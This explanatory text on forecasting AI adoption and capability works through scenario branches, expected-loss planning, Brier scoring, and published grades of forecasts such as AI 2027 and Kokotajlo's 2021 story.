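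A forecaster can put shared points like these into the central scenario and treat the disagreement as a branch. In the running example, the shared points support a central scenario in which AI spreads widely through ordinary office work while people keep it away from critical decisions. A self-improvement loop before 2030 would be a separate branch with its own probability. The forecaster should not write a scenario halfway between gradual change and a sudden leap, because neither group expects one. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground is hard to find.

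Agreement between rivals is better evidence than agreement between allies, because allies tend to share more assumptions. But these five people were looking for things to agree on and, like most AI forecasters, had seen much the same data.

### Preparing for an unlikely case

Sarma and colleagues warn about "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", and their warning applies to many corporate plans, in which the central scenario looks much like last year's budget with more AI added. A central scenario is still the right guide to what to expect, but what to prepare for also depends on how large the losses would be in each scenario and how much of them preparation could prevent.

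The imaginary bank can work this out with invented figures. In the central case, its AI system takes over routine calls as expected, and the bank loses some money if it hasn't trained its staff for the harder ones. In the severe case, a security breach forces the AI supplier to shut down for three weeks, and by then the bank no longer has enough people to answer the phones.

| | Central case | Severe case |
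|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Loss without preparation | $2 million | $80 million |
| Expected loss | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| Loss that preparation would avoid | $1 million | $40 million |
| Expected saving | $0.6 million | $2 million |
| Cost of preparation | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Expected saving minus cost | $0.1 million | $1 million |

Both kinds of preparation are worth paying for, but the severe case justifies spending twice as much, and preparing for it brings ten times the net benefit, although it is only a twelfth as likely. If a loss of $80 million could make the bank fail, the case for preparing would be stronger still, because a failed bank has no better years to offset the loss.

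The same table shows why planners can't ignore probability. The standby plan saves $40 million if the shutdown happens and costs $1 million either way, so it pays for itself only if the chance of a shutdown is above 2.5%. At 1%, the bank would spend $1 million to save an expected $400,000. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether the chance is 4% or 7%, because the decision is the same, but does need some reason to think it isn't 1%. A planner who refused to estimate the chance could justify preparing for any disaster that someone had described, and CFG alone began with 512 combinations. Contrasting scenarios are a good way to find severe cases, which can then be tested in this way.

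### The central scenario for 2030

The running example already has its numbers, so the remaining choices are which branch to describe and which signs to watch. A forecaster can compare possible branches by multiplying each one's probability by its effect. The 40% ceiling has a probability of 0.3 and would lower the central result by 14 points, which takes 4.2 points off the average. The restrictive law has a probability of 0.22 and an effect of ten points, which takes off 2.2. The main branch is therefore whether small firms find a regular use for AI. The central scenario could read:

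> At the end of 2030, 52% of US firms with employees use AI in at least one business function, up from 22% in July 2026. Sales and marketing is still the most common use, and most firms use AI to help staff, not replace them. Adoption rose fastest in mid-2028 and has slowed since. No federal law requires outside approval for AI decisions about customers or staff. There is a 43% chance that the share is between 45% and 55%, a 41% chance that it is lower and a 16% chance that it is higher. In the main alternative, many small firms try AI but find no regular use for it, and the share levels off below 40%. A share under 36% at the end of 2028 would be a sign of this. A share above 45% by then would mean that the forecast is too low. A federal approval law would lower the share by about ten points.

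The curve grows fastest when it reaches 35%, half of its ceiling. The 36% sign lies between the two curves' values for the end of 2028, which are 39% for this curve and 34% for the one with the lower ceiling. Because single readings can move by more than a point in two weeks, the forecaster should average the last six surveys of 2028 before drawing a conclusion. Looking for this sign much sooner would not help, because the two curves are only about two points apart at the end of 2027.

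The 43% applies only to the range, and the whole story is less likely than that. The story has no recession, war or notorious AI failure, though the four years to 2030 could easily include one.

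## Checking and revising the forecast

In early 2031, anyone will be able to compare the running example's forecast with the actual share of US firms that used AI at the end of 2030. The forecaster gave a 41% chance to a share below 45%, a 43% chance to a share from 45% to 55%, and a 16% chance to a higher share. No single result can prove these probabilities right or wrong, because all three outcomes were given some chance, but a scoring rule can measure how closely they matched the result. The forecaster should also check for errors before 2031.

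### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster has good *calibration* if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of a hundred events that the forecaster puts at 70%, about seventy should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists five tasks that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that it puts at about 20%. If the tasks are independent, a well-calibrated forecaster has a 74% chance of seeing at least four of the first five happen. An overconfident forecaster, whose tasks really had a 60% chance each, still has a 34% chance of seeing this, so five tasks are too few to tell the two forecasters apart reliably.

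Good calibration doesn't make a forecast useful, either. Someone who gave every US firm a 22% chance of using AI in July 2026 would have had perfect calibration, but couldn't have told a software company from a hair salon. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both qualities. For three possible ranges it is:

B = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

Here p is the probability of each range, and o is 1 for the range that happens and 0 for the other two. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). If 52% of firms use AI, the running example scores 0.41² + (0.43 − 1)² + 0.16² = 0.52. The table also shows the score for the wider forecast of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, which allowed for an error of about five points around each result.

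| Share of firms at the end of 2030 | Running example | Wider forecast | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| From 45% to 55% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Above 55% | 1.06 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

If the running example's probabilities are exactly right, its average score will be 0.62, barely better than the 0.67 from giving each range one chance in three. A single result is therefore very weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. A forecaster who believed the middle range had a 43% chance but claimed to be certain of it would expect a worse average of 1.14, scoring 0 with a probability of 0.43 and 2 otherwise.

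The score doesn't measure how far off a forecast was, so 56% and 80% count as the same miss. The ranked probability score, a variant that adds up errors at each boundary between ranges, penalizes a miss by one range less than a miss by two.

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters usually score only the probability of "yes", so scores run from 0 to 1 and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports October 2025 scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. Someone who always gave 72% to whatever happened would match the superforecasters, and 68% would match the model. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.52 above, because the scale and the difficulty of the questions are different.

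Many published records give only a hit rate. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, and 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses among ten from 2025. The report, which grades its own predictions, argues against comparing its hit rate with a coin flip because most of the predictions were of unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. The objection is fair, but without a probability for each prediction, nobody can tell whether 31 hits out of 59 is more than the forecasters should have expected.

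### Grading a story

To make a story scorable, the writer should split it into separate claims before the events, specify what would settle each one, and give each a probability. The running example's central scenario contains at least four such claims, about the share of firms, the most common use, the period of fastest growth and the absence of a federal approval law. The grader then scores each claim and sorts the misses. A miss is a *timing error* if the event happens earlier or later than the story has it, and an *error of kind* if something else happens instead. A forecaster can correct a timing error by moving dates, but an error of kind may require rewriting everything that follows from the failed claim.

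People who grade a forecast without first writing down its claims precisely tend to find matches. *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the timeline forecasts behind *AI 2027* and was more sceptical than the scenario's authors. In the scenario, the government sidelines or fires individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. The update compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge later blocked. The events are similar, but a precise written claim that people inside a company would lose their jobs would have failed. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many of the story's details were right.

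Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, has done well by most accounts. One reader graded 35 of its claims for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share judged completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the last. The reader spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts don't mean much.

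Kokotajlo reviewed the story with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected training costs above $100 million, a fight over chip exports and AI systems that work through several steps before answering. Some of his errors were in timing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, notes that the United States restricted chip exports in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as the story predicted, and that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not in 2025.

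His largest qualitative error was about propaganda. He expected AI to flood politics with it and drive liberals and conservatives onto separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but also that the effect is hard to measure from outside. A grader should sometimes mark such forecasts "unresolved". He was right about AI agents, but for a partly wrong reason. He thought companies would train them on games, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. A grader should mark the cause separately, because a forecaster who is wrong about the cause may be wrong about what comes next.

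### The grades of *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, against what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates the pace of each quantity by dividing the actual change by the change in the scenario. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted pace. Overall, the paper estimates that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

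That figure is an average by category, which the authors used because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The method they chose made them look worse, which is some reason to trust their judgment.

When a forecast is graded on pace, a wrong starting point can also look like slow progress. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland gave a grade of only 17% to *uplift*, their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. An outside reviewer in Second Thoughts considered uplift the most important part of the forecast and took the low grade as a sign that progress was far behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had overestimated uplift at the start. Suppose they had expected it to rise from 1.3 to 1.6, and it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.4. Both rises are 0.3, but measured from 1.3 the actual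 gain is only 0.1, a third of the predicted pace. The reviewer accepted the point and corrected the essay.

In a later update, AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecasts. Part of the rise may come from changes in method. The update dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and one of those, SWE-bench, had been among the slowest items. AI Futures Project also found errors of substance, as well as timing, in the story's account of mid-2026. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, which AI Futures Project doesn't think has happened. The story's leading American company is also secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff, which AI Futures Project doubts is true of any real company. A grade based on pace can't represent these errors, because it assumes that the predicted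 events will eventually happen.

They were most wrong about how much the public would care about AI, and they wonder whether they picked the wrong survey to measure it. They may have, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after it gives a bad result will end up with a record that looks better than it should. Reporting the old and new measures together is better.

Grades from people outside the project are a useful check:

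| Grader | When | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Checking in on AI-2027*, outside the project | About October 2025 | Roughly one month behind the story |
| AI Futures Project, the authors | February 2026 | About 65% of the story's pace |
| *AI 2027 Tracker*, outside the project | April 2026 | 27 of 53 predictions confirmed, ahead or on track |
| AI Futures Project, the authors | Later in 2026 | 70% to 90% of the story's pace |

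*Checking in on AI-2027* rates the forecast more generously than the project's own grades do. It puts the delay at one month after six months, which implies about 83% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the project, found that predictions about capability were mostly late, while those about security and government were often early. Its headline figure of 51% would rise to 61% if it left out nine predictions that nobody can test yet. Only 14 of the 53 predictions were confirmed, and those rated "on track" could still turn into misses. The tracker's author also wants to create urgency about AI safety and uses the project's own grades as a reference, so the two records aren't fully independent.

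### Forecasts of capability

Experts have often expected too little from AI. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. They also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about all technology.

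The LEAP panel has made similar mistakes. Its median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from results published after the survey closed that these forecasts substantially underestimate progress. The panel later forecast the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, and METR's best measurement had nearly reached that forecast before the later survey closed. At a doubling time of 131 days, the remaining gap was only about 17 days of progress.

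Not every forecast of benchmark scores has been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Most found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
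|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The SWE-bench result may be partly due to flaws in the test. Epoch AI doubted this, estimating that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. In at least 59.4% of these, the tests rejected correct answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, which would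 raise their scores. A grader should check that the benchmark is still a valid measure before blaming the forecaster.

The same people estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score on the yes-or-no scale was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The ratings depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as on its models, and three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by.

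Some forecasts of capability were much too high. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also lists a forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, but none did. Bold individual claims like these attract attention, so they are a poor sample of what most forecasters expected.

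### Forecasts of deployment and jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years have now passed. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025 and average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

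Hinton's 2016 remark combined a forecast of capability with advice that made sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. The forecast was partly right, since AI systems match radiologists on some kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and reading each scan faster can lead doctors to order more scans. Following the advice would have been a mistake even if the systems had improved exactly as Hinton expected.

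Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability above 0.7 that computers could fully take them over. Many people remember this figure as a forecast that nearly half of American jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could fully take over, trained a statistical model on the answers, and applied it to 702 occupations, using nine characteristics such as the need for originality or finger dexterity.

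"The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated that 47% of US jobs were in occupations that could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but it did not estimate how many actually would be. The figure measured technical possibility and did not account for wages, regulation or whether firms would want to switch. US payroll employment has grown by more than 20 million since 2013, which disproves the popular reading that nearly half of jobs would disappear, but not the paper's claim. That claim is hard to test because it has no firm date and nobody has measured how many of those occupations a computer could now take over.

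Whatever the outcome, the method also has a weakness, because it rates whole occupations and most occupations mix tasks that a computer can do with tasks that it can't. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks that individual workers do and put only about 9% of jobs at high risk. A forecaster can't sensibly average 9% and 47%, because the gap comes from rating particular jobs rather than whole occupations.

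### Is capability underrated and deployment overrated?

These cases, like the robotaxi promises of 2019, suggest that forecasters generally underrate what AI will be able to do and overrate how fast people will put it to work. There are serious exceptions, and the largest is revenue. Even the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey expected little more than half of the actual figure. Epoch AI found that the survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the miss, because tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

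In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he told Collier that the real number was already in the billions. He thinks he slightly underestimated how far AI would spread, but he expected new chip factories to open much sooner than they did. In *AI 2027*, OpenAI's closest fictional counterpart earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's actual rate was about $20 billion.

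An example on the other side shows how quickly such a verdict can change. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard for an essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027, judges AI revenue well behind the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year. The most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. But in August, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's run rate alone had passed $60 billion by the end of July. The scorecard had sensibly listed in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

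High revenue doesn't settle the matter, because customers can pay for AI without changing much of what they do. The reviewer in Second Thoughts finds the revenue enormous for such a young technology but low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores suggest, and attributes the shortfall to the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. That reading is reasonable, and it means people looking at the same figures can disagree about whether deployment is surprisingly fast or surprisingly slow.

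The evidence supports a narrower rule, which is that forecasters have tended to overestimate how soon AI would replace an occupation or operate in the physical world, and to underestimate its user numbers and revenue. This rule rests on a handful of cases, several of which are famous because the forecasts were wrong. US firms' six-month forecasts of their own AI use, by comparison, have been about right. The running example counts a firm as soon as it uses AI in one function, so it is more like a forecast of user numbers or revenue than one about radiology. Hinton's error about radiologists is therefore not a good reason to lower it.

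### A routine for revision

Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting has no stock of settled forecasts to check calibration against, so forecasters have to learn partly from early signs. They recommend following several imperfect indicators instead of one, and warn that yearly reviews could be too slow if progress is fast. In the running example, the forecaster can decide in advance what to watch and how to respond. The thresholds for small firms and the changes in probability are invented.

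| Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last six Census surveys of 2028 | Below 36% or above 45% | Recalculate the weights of the three ceilings |
| Share of the smallest firms using AI, end of 2027 | Below 26% | Raise the weight of the 40% ceiling |
| A serious AI incident | 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage | Raise the law's probability from 0.22 to 0.50 |
| No such incident by the end of 2029 | – | Lower the law's probability to 0.10 |

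Suppose the six surveys at the end of 2028 average 35%. The curves predicted 34% with the 40% ceiling, 39% with the 70% ceiling and 41% with the 95% ceiling. If the error in each prediction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the result is 6.5 times as likely under the 40% ceiling as under the 70% ceiling. *Bayes' rule* multiplies each ceiling's old weight by how likely the result was under that ceiling, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The old weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. If the law's probability is still 0.22, the chance of a share below 45% at the end of 2030 rises from 0.41 to about 0.84.

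If the error were four points instead of two, the weights would change much less, to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10. The forecaster should therefore choose the error before seeing the result. Otherwise it is easy to assume a larger error when the result is unwelcome.

The autumn 2026 readings, which were higher than all three curves, already test this discipline. Refitting the curve with the 70% ceiling to the newest reading, 25.0%, would raise the projection for 2030 from 52% to about 58%. But the Bureau had just replaced its sample, so the error could be in the curve's level, as with uplift in *AI 2027*, rather than its speed. The share rose by 0.4 points in the four weeks to 1 November, close to the half-point that the curve implies, but this is only weak evidence that the speed is right because the wording changed in the same month. A sensible forecaster would leave the forecast unchanged, record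 that it may be too low, and set a date to check growth within the new sample.

Each entry in such a record needs the date, the old and new numbers, and the reason for the change. It helps to distinguish new evidence from corrected mistakes, changed methods and changed questions. AI Futures Project does much of this. For example, one of its forecasters thought its model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030, and lowered the figure to 60%, partly to allow for things the model leaves out. Kokotajlo draws some confidence from three methods that gave nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

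### Why revisions move in opposite directions

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means a system so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus seemed to be moving their dates later. In December 2024 their median date for the first general AI system was 2031, according to 80,000 Hours. In July 2026 it was October 2032, according to Metaculus's own list of questions.

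The two groups were forecasting different events. The Metaculus question requires some skill with robots, so better coding agents won't necessarily bring its date much closer. The periods differ as well. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also moved their dates later during 2025, when progress was a little slower than they expected, and the April 2026 revisions partly reversed that.

A later date may not even mean that forecasters think progress has slowed. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, however long people have already waited. The median is then between six and seven years away, and each year without the event moves it a year later, even if nobody has learned anything about AI. About nineteen months passed between the two Metaculus readings, and the median moved by one to two years, so the expected wait hardly changed.

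FutureSearch gives two reasons for Kokotajlo's earlier date. METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, which is evidence of faster progress. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of how capable a system must be to count as an automated coder. Lowering that estimate brings the date forward even if progress continues at the same speed.

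Later in the year, Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed what they were forecasting. They had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed the dates didn't. They decided that all their future forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. A bank that wants to know when such systems will be on sale has to add its own allowance for delay, and it can't treat the difference between an old date and a new one as a change of opinion about AI.
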